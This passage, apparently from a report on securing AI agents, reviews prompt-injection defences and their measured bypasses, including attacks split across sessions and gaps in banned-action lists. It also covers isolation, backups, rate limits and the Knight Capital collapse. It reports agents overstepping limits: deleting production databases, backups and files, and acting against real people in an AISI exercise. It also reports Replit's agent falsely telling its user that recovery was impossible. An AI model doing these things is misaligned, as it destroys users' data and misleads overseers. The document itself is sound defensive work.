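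| Travel | Emails data out | 90.0% | 0% |
| Travel | Makes bookings or calendar entries | 86.7% | 0% |
| Slack | Posts data on a web page | 100% | 0% |
| Slack | Sends data in a direct message | 100% | 0% |
| Slack | Removes a user | 0% | 0% |
| Slack | Fetches a web page | 100% | 0% |

Attacks that send data or money out ("exfiltration") succeeded in 75 to 100 per cent of cases without the gateway and in none with it. Across the four settings, the success rate fell from 38.6 to 4.0 per cent for destructive attacks and from 90.5 to 12.1 per cent for manipulation, such as adding calendar events or changing payments. Attempts to remove a Slack user failed even without the gateway, so their failure can't be attributed to it.

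The figures without the gateway are much higher than a real attacker would achieve, because the model has no chance to resist. Muruaga cites a public competition with 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, in which each model complied with between 0.5 and 8.5 per cent of attacks.

Eighteen attacks got past the gateway. Four deleted files, because the list didn't ban reading and then deleting. The other 14 created calendar events or changed scheduled payments in sessions where the user's task involved the same type of action. Muruaga doesn't count either problem as a core limitation. That seems fair for the four deletions, which one more entry on the list would have stopped, but the other 14 happened because the design judges actions by type.

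Muruaga tested the gateway on the 1,054 cases of the InjecAgent benchmark without running a live model. Muruaga's software checked whether the gateway would refuse the attacker's tool, given what the agent had already done. The gateway blocked all 544 attempts at data theft, but 60.4 per cent of the 510 direct-harm attacks passed, because they need only one action and the agent had permission for it. When Muruaga removed a single pair from the list, the share of attacks that passed rose to 39.9 per cent for data theft and 82.0 per cent for direct harm.

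Results were similar on Agent Security Bench (ASB), which has 400 attack tools. The gateway stopped all 200 disruptive tools but only 140 of the 200 stealthy ones. The other 60 got through because two kinds of data-export tool were labelled "write" instead of "send outside" in the test. Removing one banned pair from the list raised the overall attack success rate from 15 to 80 per cent. An organisation that wrote its own list would have no benchmark for finding a pair it had forgotten.

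The gateway also stopped some legitimate work. Muruaga ran 949 combinations with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and counted how often the agent finished the user's task. When the gateway refused everything that needed approval, completion fell by 13.9 percentage points, from about 84 to about 70 per cent. When a simulated person granted those approvals, it fell by 8.6 points. Completion fell most in banking, from 68.8 per cent to 50.0 without approvals and to 58.8 with them. In travel, it fell by four points without approvals and not at all with them. A simulated person answers instantly and never gets tired, so the 8.6 points don't include the effects of delay and fatigue in a real company.

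Muruaga also tried 24 attacks designed with full knowledge of the gateway, which blocked 23. The remaining one split the reading and the sending across two sessions.

### Tracking where data came from

A system can track the data itself instead of banning combinations of actions. Debenedetti and colleagues published a design of this kind, CaMeL, in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, explains how CaMeL separates planning from reading. Suppose an employee asks an agent to find a supplier's address in the latest email and send the contract there.

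1. A planning model sees only the employee's request. It writes a short program: fetch the email, extract the address, send the contract.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address.
3. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its source and with the people who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares these tags with the company's policy.

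An injection in the email cannot add a step to the program, because the planning model never sees the email. The injection can make the second model return the attacker's address. But the tags show that the address came from an untrusted email and that only certain people may read the contract, so the policy can block the contract from being sent.

The planning model has to write the whole program before seeing any results. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) therefore had to specify the exact format of each tool's output in the tool's description. A request like "do whatever is on my to-do list" is harder, because the steps depend on what the list contains. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a screen. Its planner writes branches in advance for what the screen might show.

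*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design that lets the agent plan step by step. Every piece of data carries one label that marks it as trusted or untrusted and another that lists who may read it. Data made from several sources is trusted only if all of them are, and only people who may read every source may read the result. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

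When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES puts it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool, or have a separate model without tools summarise its contents. It can also open the variable, but from then on the whole conversation counts as untrusted. FIDES allows a tool call with consequences only if the decision to make it came from a trusted conversation, and it allows a tool call to send data only to people on that data's list of permitted readers.

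FIDES can make an exception for very short answers. If the separate model may answer only yes or no, the policy can let the planner act on the answer, since a single bit is too small to carry an injected instruction. An attacker could still change the answer itself, for example to get a £30 refund by making the model say that a photo shows a broken kettle when it doesn't.

With GPT-4o, 152 injections in AgentDojo succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES. With the policy checks turned off, 21 succeeded against FIDES, so hiding the data did not stop every injection by itself. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking.

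| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding untrusted data in variables recovers much of the performance lost to the checks, except in travel tasks, where the rules allow most tools anyway. A better model also helps. Replacing GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1 raised the travel figure for FIDES from 41 to 68 per cent.

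Costa and colleagues labelled a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. This tests the mechanism cleanly, but a company has to guess which fields an attacker will use.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that comparisons like the one in the table are unfair to FIDES, because in practice an ordinary agent asks a person before every action with consequences, while FIDES needs to ask only when an action breaks a rule. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent needed 48.2 approvals over the whole benchmark and FIDES needed 18.8, for a similar number of completed tasks. Their own agent, Prudentia, also tells the planner what the rules are. It completed 59.1 per cent of tasks with no approvals, compared with 24.3 per cent for the ordinary agent. People may also answer requests more carefully when they get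 fewer of them. NIST warns that people who get too many start to click "allow" without reading.

For the shop, labels are more precise than banned pairs. They would let the agent email a customer's record to that customer but to no one else. But somebody has to label the data and keep the labels accurate. Muruaga considers tracking at this level infeasible for agents whose inner workings are hidden, and offers banned combinations as a coarser substitute.

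### Rules for each tool and argument

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) limits the details of each tool call, details that Muruaga's gateway does not check. A rule might allow refunds only on order 4417 and only up to £30. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

Nobody could write such rules by hand for every request, so a language model writes them from the user's task and revises them as the agent learns more. Because an attacker might fool this model too, a solver (a program that settles logical questions exactly) compares the new rules with the old. Progent applies the new rules at once if they only remove permissions, but a fooled model cannot give the agent new permissions without someone's approval. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6 per cent of the revisions needed approval.

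Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on ASB, with little change in the tasks completed. In these tests, Shi and colleagues approved every addition to the rules automatically, to imitate a careless user. Automatic approval removes the guarantee, so the results reflect how well the model wrote the rules. When a person reviewed the first set of rules and every addition on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust.

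Muruaga compared the gateway with an earlier version of Progent that used handwritten rules. Neither let an attack through, and Progent completed 1.6 percentage points more tasks. Progent's rules don't track combinations or delegation the way Muruaga's do. A company could use both systems.

### Results on newer tests

Later measurements by other researchers are less favorable. When *SecureClaw* (2026) ran the published versions of CaMeL and Progent on the same AgentDojo cases, CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Progent let 24 attacks through and completed 59 tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) had described CaMeL as stopping nearly all attacks in AgentDojo while keeping "comparable task performance".

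*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) found that no attack succeeded on selected older test cases, even without a defence, because the model was recent. Such cases therefore can't show whether a defence works. On newly written cases, 17.5 per cent of attacks succeeded without a defence and 2.5 per cent with CaMeL, which completed 27.5 per cent of the tasks. PromptArmor, a filter that uses a language model to remove suspected injections, let through 7.5 per cent of attacks but completed 90 per cent of the tasks. (All the rates are multiples of 2.5 per cent, so there may have been only 40 cases, and CaMeL's 2.5 per cent may represent a single attack.) A shop that risks at most a few wrong refunds might reasonably prefer PromptArmor.

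*INFUSE* (2026) adapted both designs to agents that work through a command line. Neither produced a statistically significant reduction in attacks, and Progent cut task completion by 64 to 75 per cent on three of the four models with reported figures. The paper limits this finding to its own adaptations. A likely reason for the weak protection is that an agent can do almost anything through a command line, so a rule that allows this one tool allows a great deal. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, running CaMeL separately on each agent does not preserve its guarantee once the agents delegate to one another, so the paper adds restrictions on the messages between them.

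The attacks in most of these benchmarks are also fixed in advance. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) pointed out in June that nobody yet knew whether the near-zero rates would hold up against an attacker who knows the rules and keeps adjusting the attack. Such an attacker might forge the labels that mark a source as trusted, or talk a person into approving. This is a reasonable worry, because Kolluri and colleagues cite a study that got past one combination of trained defences every time and past 12 others with similar ease. Those defences relied on a model's judgement, a weakness that rules outside the model don't share, though the rules can still be wrong or incomplete.

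Muruaga's findings of zero successful attacks need the same caution. If InjecAgent's 544 theft cases were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would still be compatible with a true rate of about one in 180. But the cases are not a random sample, and a real attacker would look for the pair missing from the list. All of Muruaga's tests use simulated companies, and each AgentDojo attack comes at one fixed point, just after the first legitimate step. These tests cannot show how often attacks would succeed in a real business, or whether its staff would write a complete list.

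### Harm within the agent's permissions

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave agents open internet access so that they could download tools for a security exercise. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents used that access to take unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, without breaking out of their test environment. Bhushan uses the case to distinguish agents that defeat a security control from agents that use access they already have to go beyond their task. Allowing the agents only to download those tools would probably have prevented most of these actions. The institute is now adding finer network controls and will require a reason each time it grants internet access.

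Narrower permissions would not stop a customer from getting a refund by falsely claiming that a kettle was broken. If the agent believes the lie, the refund comes from the right agent, concerns the right order, fits the budget and belongs to the declared task. Muruaga's gateway allows it for the same reason that it allowed 60.4 per cent of the direct-harm attacks in the InjecAgent benchmark. Progent allows it because its rule permits a £30 refund on order 4417.

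CaMeL and FIDES assume that the person making the request is honest and that the danger comes from what the agent reads. In the shop, that person is the customer. The shop could label every customer's message as untrusted, but then the agent would need a person's approval for every refund. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that data tracking does not catch a model that misreads its task, so an honest customer can get a wrong refund as well. The shop can ask for a photo, which the customer may fake, or pay somebody to inspect returned kettles. Otherwise its losses depend on how much the payment system will pay out before someone notices.

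## Keeping components, data and backups apart

Suppose the shop runs its refund agent, its website and its order database on one rented server. If the agent fills the disk with photos of broken kettles, the database can't save new orders and the website stops selling. The three make up a *failure domain*, a set of components that one fault can bring down together. The shop can separate them in several ways:

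- **Processes.** The operating system stops one running program from overwriting another's memory, so a crash in the agent leaves the website running.
- **Accounts.** If the database needs a different login, somebody who steals the agent's login can't use it there.
- **Networks.** If the network blocks connections between the agent and the database, a hijacked agent can't reach the database at all.
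- **Data stores.** If the agent keeps its files on its own disk, it can fill or wipe that disk without touching the orders.

Each kind of separation protects against only some faults. Two databases in different cities won't burn in the same fire, but a thief can still destroy both by stealing one login that has permission to delete them. Whether two things count as separate therefore depends on which fault they are being protected from.

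### Two programs checked against known flaws

Some of the best evidence for isolation comes from ordinary software, because researchers can check new designs against known flaws.

OpenSSH lets people log in to a computer from elsewhere. Its server program needs the powers of the superuser, the account that can do anything on the machine, and it needs them for as long as a connection lasts. An exploitable programming error could therefore give those powers to a stranger who had not even logged in. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, describe how they split the program in two:

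1. For each connection, a privileged process called the monitor starts a child process that has no privileges.
2. The child handles everything that arrives over the network. Its view of the file system is an empty folder that it can't write to.
3. When the child needs something privileged, it asks the monitor. For example, the server has to prove its identity with a secret key. The child asks for a signature and never receives the key.
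4. The monitor accepts only requests that make sense at that stage of the login. At first there are two. After the encryption is set up, the only valid request is to look up a user name. The monitor shuts down if it gets an invalid request.
5. After the login succeeds, a new child takes over with that user's ordinary privileges and no others.

After the split, 17,589 lines of code ran without special privileges and 8,391 lines ran with them. If errors are spread evenly through the code, about two thirds of them can no longer give an attacker extra privileges. Reviewers can also concentrate on the third of the code that is still privileged, which is the audit benefit that Saltzer and Schroeder described in 1975.

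Provos and colleagues then looked at five known flaws, some of which nobody had discovered when they built the new version, and found that the split contained all five. One was in a compression library written by others, so no review of OpenSSH's own code could have found it. But the paper presents the five as examples, not a full count, and none was in the privileged third of the code, where the split gives no protection.

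The split required changing only about 950 of the 44,000 existing lines of code and adding about 3,000. It slowed an uncompressed login only slightly, from 0.767 to 0.774 seconds. OpenSSH later made the split mandatory.

*The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (Barth, Jackson and Reis, 2008) applied the same idea to the browser behind Google Chrome. A *rendering engine* reads web pages and turns them into pictures. It runs in a sandbox, which stops it from opening the user's files. A second part, the *browser kernel*, handles files, the network and the screen, but avoids reading complicated material from the web. When a website supplies an icon, for instance, the kernel downloads the file, sends it to the rendering engine to decode, and gets back a plain grid of pixels.

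Barth and colleagues worked out which part of Chromium would have contained each of the 129 flaws patched in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari in the year to July 2008.

| | All flaws | Flaws that let an attacker run any code |
|---|---|---|
| Rendering engine (sandboxed) | 87 | 38 |
| Browser kernel | 33 | 11 |
| Could not be classified | 9 | 5 |
| Total | 129 | 54 |

The sandbox would have limited the damage from 38 of the 54 most serious flaws, or 70 per cent. More sandboxing would not have helped with 8 of the 11 serious flaws in the kernel. In those cases the browser passed something to the operating system without checking it properly, and some part of a browser has to make such requests.

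Flaws also appear to be spread unevenly through the code. Chromium's rendering engine had about 1 million lines of code and its kernel about 700,000, so the engine had 87 flaws per million lines and the kernel 47. The comparison is rough because the flaws came from other browsers. A designer who puts the riskiest code in the sandbox can therefore contain a larger share of the flaws than the sandbox's share of the code implies.

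The sandbox protected the user's files but not their accounts on other websites. An attacker who took over the rendering engine could still read the cookies that kept the user logged in to every site. Barth and colleagues accepted this because stricter isolation would have broken many existing sites. For the same reason, they let plug-ins such as Flash run outside the sandbox with all of the user's privileges.

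While building Chromium, its developers found a flaw in it that illustrates both results. A malicious page could make the rendering engine request any address and pass the contents it received to the attacker. The kernel blocked requests for files on the user's disk but fetched pages from other websites.

For the shop, the payment service can do the monitor's job. It holds the key to the payment account, and the agent can only ask it for a refund. CaMeL and FIDES already use something like the rendering engine when they give untrusted emails to a model that has no tools. But the payment service has a harder task than OpenSSH's monitor. Every login goes through the same steps, so the monitor can check whether a request is allowed at that point, while a refund agent's next legitimate request depends on what the customer wrote. As in Chromium, if the payment service doesn't check requests properly,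 isolating the agent further won't help.

### Spreading customers over servers

A company that serves thousands of customers can also separate them from one another. *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* explains how AWS, Amazon's cloud business, does this. Suppose eight servers share all the work, and one customer sends a request that crashes any server that handles it. When the first server fails, the request moves to the second, and so on until all eight are down.

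If the company divides the servers into four fixed pairs and gives each customer one pair, the bad customer can crash only two servers. Every other customer on that pair also loses service, so the crash affects a quarter of all customers.

*Shuffle sharding* uses the same eight servers but gives each customer any two of them. There are (8 × 7) ÷ 2 = 28 possible pairs. If the bad customer has servers 1 and 4, the other customers fall into three groups:

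| Servers shared with the bad customer | Number of pairs | Share of customers | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 3.6% | No service |
| One | 12 | 42.9% | One server still works |
| None | 15 | 53.6% | No effect |

One customer in 28 loses service completely, compared with one in four under fixed pairs. Two bad customers with no server in common would crash four servers, cutting off 6 of the 28 pairs, or 21 per cent of customers. Under fixed pairs, half of customers would lose service.

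This works only if customers' software tries the second server when the first doesn't answer. Without retries, the 12 pairs in the middle row would lose half their requests, and the total lost would be (1 + 12 × ½) ÷ 28, a quarter again, because two of the eight servers are down under either arrangement. Shuffle sharding spreads the loss across more customers but leaves nearly every customer with a working server to try.

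The advantage grows quickly with the number of servers. Route 53, Amazon's service for looking up website addresses, has 2,048 virtual servers and assigns four to each website. That allows about 730 billion combinations, and Amazon makes sure no two websites share more than two servers.

The same arrangement can make a leak worse. Suppose each server runs an agent that can read the records of every customer assigned to it, and the bad customer hijacks the agents on servers 1 and 4 instead of crashing them. With fixed pairs, the hijacked agents can read the records of a quarter of the customers. With shuffled pairs, they can read the records of all customers in the first two rows of the table, which is 13 of the 28 pairs, or 46 per cent. A retry can't undo the leak, so a company that uses shuffle sharding for agents should also limit each agent's access to the customer it is currently serving.

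### Agents that deleted databases

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, whose users build software by describing what they want. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database anyway, with records on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that restoring the earlier version wouldn't work, but he recovered the data manually.

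The freeze was an instruction, so it worked only if the agent obeyed it. Software teams normally keep a *development* database for building and testing and a separate *production* database for real users. Replit's agent was working in development but could reach production. The company's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said this "should never be possible", and Replit began to separate the two databases automatically. According to The Stack, Masad also said Replit had backups that could restore a whole project with one click.

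The database address in Replit's agent sessions now leads only to the development database, and the published app gets a different address. According to Replit's documentation, the agent can't modify the production database. But when the user publishes a new version, Replit applies any changes in the development database's structure to production, including deleted tables and columns. If an agent deleted a table in development and the user published without noticing, the table would therefore be deleted in production too.

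The PocketOS deletion in April 2026 also began outside production. The agent was working in staging, a copy of the system for testing changes, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. Its account-wide token let it reach production, where its request deleted the database and the backups attached to the storage volume. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

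In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak traces the loss of the backups to a single identity that could delete both the live data and the backups. The two may have looked separate in a diagram, but after deleting the data, the agent needed no further permission to delete the backups.

The deletion made PocketOS's backups look unavailable on Railway's website. But Railway says it also keeps disaster backups at another site, which the token didn't reach, in case of fires or hardware failures. It keeps these whether or not the customer has set up any backups. Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy the recovered data came from, but it must have been one that the request didn't destroy.

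Another Railway customer lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, and asked for help in a thread on Railway's support forum, *Postgress volume lost*. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent. Since the PocketOS incident, Railway also applies its 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API, and it now delays the deletion of backups.

On 4 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago who had wanted some pages renumbered. According to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026), the files survived in Dropbox's version history, which Claude couldn't reach. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an apparently worse case, in which an agent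 with access to a production server wiped a finished season of television.

These accounts come from the people and companies involved and from the press. They show that such failures happen, but not how often. They also can't show what share of attempted database deletions good separation prevents, because blocked attempts rarely make the news.

### Backups under a separate login

Jarmak concludes from the PocketOS case that no login available to an agent should be able to delete, rewrite or replace a backup, or shorten the time the company keeps it. The last of these is easy to overlook. If the shop keeps backups for 30 days and the agent can change that setting to one day, the shop's own software will delete 29 days of backups.

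Only a separate administrative account should be able to change backups. The agent should have no way to get access to that account, even through the process it uses to request extra permissions for other work. If the agent needs to know whether last night's backup succeeded, it can check a read-only status page.

Jarmak warns against restricting what an agent can see as tightly as what it can change. One company reported that, over a year of using internal agents, those with very narrow permissions made decisions from incomplete information, while those with broad permissions turned small mistakes into large ones. An agent investigating a failed software release, for example, can be allowed to read all the logs and settings but not change them.

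Some platforms offer only one type of login, which can do everything. In that case Jarmak suggests routing the agent's requests through another service that accepts only certain kinds, or running the agent in a disposable copy of the system. If neither is possible, a person has to approve each destructive action.

Jarmak's tests of allowed and forbidden actions apply here too, and the shop also has to check that it can restore a backup. A full set of tests might look like this:

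| Login | What the tester tries | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's | Refund £30 on a test order | Succeeds |
| The agent's | Delete the order database | The database refuses |
| The agent's | Delete last night's backup | The backup service refuses |
| The agent's | Cut the backup period from 30 days to one | The backup service refuses |
| The agent's | Create a new login with backup rights | The login service refuses |
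| Backup administrator's | Restore last night's backup to an empty server | Order 4417 is there, and the website can use the data |

The restoration should go to an empty server so that a bad backup can't overwrite good data. Timing the restoration is also useful. If restoring the database takes nine hours, the shop should know that before customers are waiting for it.

Even a backup that passes these tests can't fix everything. If the shop makes one every midnight and the agent deletes the database at 5 pm, the day's orders are lost unless they are also stored elsewhere, such as in the payment system. If the agent corrupts addresses for 40 days before anyone notices, all 30 backups contain some of the damage. Backups also don't prevent leaks, and each one is another copy of the customer list that somebody could steal.

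### How separated parts fail together

Dividing a system into parts often creates a new component that all the parts depend on. Separate agents may log in through the same identity service, take jobs from the same queue or get their software from the same supplier. In the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a shared service linked runs that were supposed to be separate.

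Jarmak describes a small case in which several coding agents worked in separate folders, which kept their edits apart. But a single controller set the starting version of the code for all of them, and it gave several the wrong one. A check on the code repository blocked one agent's changes, but by then others had already done work on the wrong version. The folders were also not fully separate, because they shared records in the underlying version-control system.

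A link between folders can undo their separation. In September 2026, a coding agent deleted 48,000 files after the developer had told it to change only a test copy. According to Cross, a Windows feature that makes one folder lead to another had linked the test copy to the real project.

Unconnected agents can also fail together if they are copies of the same agent. Under its tighter limits, the large retailer's refund agent can lose at most $8,000 in four hours. If the retailer runs 50 copies and a customer finds a message that fools one, the same message will probably fool the others, and together they can lose up to $400,000 in four hours.

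Suppose each copy has a 2 per cent chance a year of such a failure. The expected loss is 50 × 2% × $8,000 = $8,000 a year, however the failures are related. The range of outcomes is very different:

| | If the copies fail independently | If all the copies fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one failure in a year | 64% | 2% |
| Chance that five or more copies fail in a year | 0.3% | 2% |
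| Loss when a failure happens | Usually $8,000 or $16,000 | $400,000 |

Copies of an AI system probably share some failures but not others. One copy may misread a photo of a kettle when the rest don't, but a flaw in the model or an error in the instructions affects every copy. Giving each copy its own server and login, as the earlier parts of this section recommend, doesn't prevent either of these shared failures.

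The retailer could run half its copies on another company's model. If a message fooled only one of the models, the most it could lose would fall to $200,000. The benefit depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If each had picked at random from three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

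Those were errors on test questions and in screening job applicants, so they don't measure how often one prompt injection fools two models. In *aiAuthZ*'s tests, one model refused an attack that another carried out, which suggests that mixing models helps against some attacks. When a company has a second agent check the first one's work, the reviewer may have the same biases from training or rely on the same misleading documents, as Jarmak points out. A check that doesn't use a model, such as running the software's tests or looking up an order in the database, avoids the shared training biases.

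A fault in a shared component can affect many organisations at once, even if their networks are unconnected. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to software that ran deep inside its customers' Windows computers. About 8.5 million machines crashed, by Microsoft's estimate, at airlines, hospitals, banks and other organisations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that didn't repair the computers that had already crashed, and staff had to fix many of them by hand.

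CrowdStrike afterwards began to release such updates in stages. The retailer could do the same by giving a new model or a new set of instructions to five of its 50 copies first. If the change was faulty and somebody noticed before the other copies received it, the retailer could lose at most $40,000 in four hours. Releasing in stages doesn't help against a message that already fools all 50 copies. To limit that loss, the payment system could cap the copies' combined payments at, say, $20,000 a day. But three hijacked copies could then use up the shared budget and leave the other 47 unable to pay honest customers until the next day.

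## Limiting speed and stopping a fault that has spread

Once permissions and separation have determined what an agent can reach, a second group of limits determines how much it can do there before anyone steps in. The large retailer's tighter limits of $100 a refund and 20 refunds an hour cap its agent's losses at $8,000 in the four hours before someone stops it. The table applies each limit in this group separately to the retailer's worst case.

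| Limit | Part of the calculation it changes | New worst case |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10 refunds an hour | Actions per hour | $4,000 |
| At most $3,000 in refunds a day | The total, whatever the other numbers are | $3,000 |
| Permission that expires after an hour | Hours until stopped | $2,000 |
| Someone revokes the permission after half an hour | Hours until stopped | $1,000 |
| Six-hour wait before the money leaves | Hours until stopped, minus six | $0 |
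| Rollback | Value per action, after the event | Depends on how much the banks return |
| Release to 5 of 50 copies first | Number of copies | $40,000 instead of $400,000 |

The daily cap is the most dependable of these because it holds even if somebody has misjudged the other numbers. But the payment system has to deduct each refund from the day's remaining allowance before paying it, as Muruaga's gateway does with its budgets. If it deducted afterwards, it would approve a hundred simultaneous $100 requests against the same $3,000 and pay out $10,000. The cap also resets each day, so a fault that wastes $2,900 a day never reaches it and costs $87,000 in a month, unless someone looks at the totals.

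Muruaga's budgets also cap computing cost, which stops an agent that is stuck in a loop even if the only harm is the cost of running it. Retries need a cap too. If the payment system slows down and every copy of the agent immediately repeats its failed requests, the extra load arrives when the system can least handle it, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out.

An expiring permission limits the loss from a fault even if nobody notices it, as long as renewing the permission requires something a faulty agent can't supply, such as a person's approval. If software renews the permission automatically every hour, the expiry doesn't limit the loss.

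A delay, by contrast, helps only if somebody notices the fault while the refunds are still waiting. If that takes six and a half hours, as it did in the October break-in at Railway, a retailer with a six-hour delay loses $1,000 in refunds from the first half hour and can cancel the rest. Every honest customer also waits six hours, so a company would probably delay only actions that are hard to reverse. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that people must decide in advance which actions those are, rather than let the agent decide as it works. For example, a security agent might be free to block a suspicious connection for a short time but need an operator's confirmation to change the rules permanently.

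Staged release can apply to authority as well as to new software. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends widening an agent's authority one step at a time within each type of action. A month of correct refunds might justify a higher refund ceiling, but it gives little reason to let the agent change customers' addresses.

### Making a stop take effect

Revoking an agent's authority saves money only if the agent stops acting. The protocols that connect agents often don't guarantee this. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) compared the controls that several of them offer. Under A2A, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, an operator can request a cancellation, "but success is not guaranteed". Under the Model Context Protocol, the program that receives a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work".

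Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used frameworks for building agents and found that none guaranteed that actions would stop taking effect after a pause, cancellation or timeout. Sending every action through a separate gate outside the framework closed the gaps.

An agent may also keep working because nobody has told it to stop. Suppose the retailer takes a batch of refunds away from a slow copy of the agent and gives it to another. If the first copy is still working through the batch, some customers could get two refunds. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* addresses this problem by numbering each assignment. The payment system then rejects any refund with an old number, even if the first copy never receives the message to stop.

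Rolling a system back to a backup can recover lost data, but it also can't recall an email or a payment, and running the work again may repeat them. LangGraph, an agent framework, can restart a group of agents from a saved point. When Zhan and colleagues used this feature to recover from faults, LangGraph reran 111 tasks and repeated 25 actions outside the system.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes

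Stockbrokers faced these problems before AI agents existed, because their trading programs could already send thousands of orders a second. In 2012 Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, traces its collapse on 1 August of that year to a program that splits each customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to the market:

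1. Until 2003, the program had a function called Power Peg. A counter told it to stop once it had bought or sold everything the customer wanted. Knight then stopped using Power Peg but left it on its servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program. It didn't retest Power Peg, which could no longer tell when an order was complete.
3. From 27 July 2012, Knight installed new code on a few servers at a time. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.
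4. On 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth received 212 small customer orders, switched on Power Peg and kept sending orders to the market.

In 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

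That is nearly 1,500 trades a second, averaging about 100 shares each. The typical order was small and the damage came from the rate and total volume of trading, so a limit on the size of a single order would have done little.

Knight had a $2 million ceiling on the account that received the unwanted shares, but it hadn't connected the ceiling to the program that sent the orders. Like a refund limit that appears only in an agent's instructions, the ceiling depended on somebody acting on it. If the positions grew steadily, they passed $2 million in the first second. Had the program stopped there, a loss in the same proportion as the actual one would have been about $140,000.

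The staff who could have acted had poor information. Their monitoring screen showed positions only after the trades had happened. It sent no alerts, didn't display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw positions building up in the account when the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where these came from because the account held positions from several sources. Earlier that morning, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them before the market opened.

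Technicians then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, but this made things worse because new orders switched on Power Peg there too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so it kept trading while the technicians looked for the cause.

### Why the market access rule didn't prevent it

Regulators had already required limits of the kind that would have helped. The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, and the rule was fully in force by the end of November 2011. Its text, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires a broker's controls to reject:

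- orders that would take a customer or the whole firm over a pre-set credit or capital limit,
- orders outside sensible limits on price or size, whether singly or "over a short period of time", and
- orders that appear to be duplicates.

The first and third of these describe what Power Peg did. The rule also requires a review at least once a year and an annual certificate from the chief executive. But each firm has to build its own controls and judge whether they are good enough. According to the SEC, Knight's compliance staff mostly listed the controls the firm already had and confirmed that they worked as intended. They didn't consider what would happen if the program that sent the orders went wrong.

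Knight's checks were also in the wrong place. Several examined orders before that program received them, and the 212 customer orders were valid. The error arose after those checks, and no check compared the program's output with its input. The equivalent mistake with an AI agent would be to screen customers' messages but put no limit on the payments the agent makes in response.

Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could also send bad orders. It later paid $12 million to settle the charges over the August losses. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

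A later mistake at Citigroup shows that working limits can reduce damage even when others are missing. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, a London trader meant to sell $58 million of shares in May 2022 but typed the amount into the wrong field and created orders for $444 billion. Two automatic blocks that the trader couldn't override stopped $248 billion of these orders. The trader overrode every warning in a pop-up that contained 711 messages but showed only 18 lines at a time.

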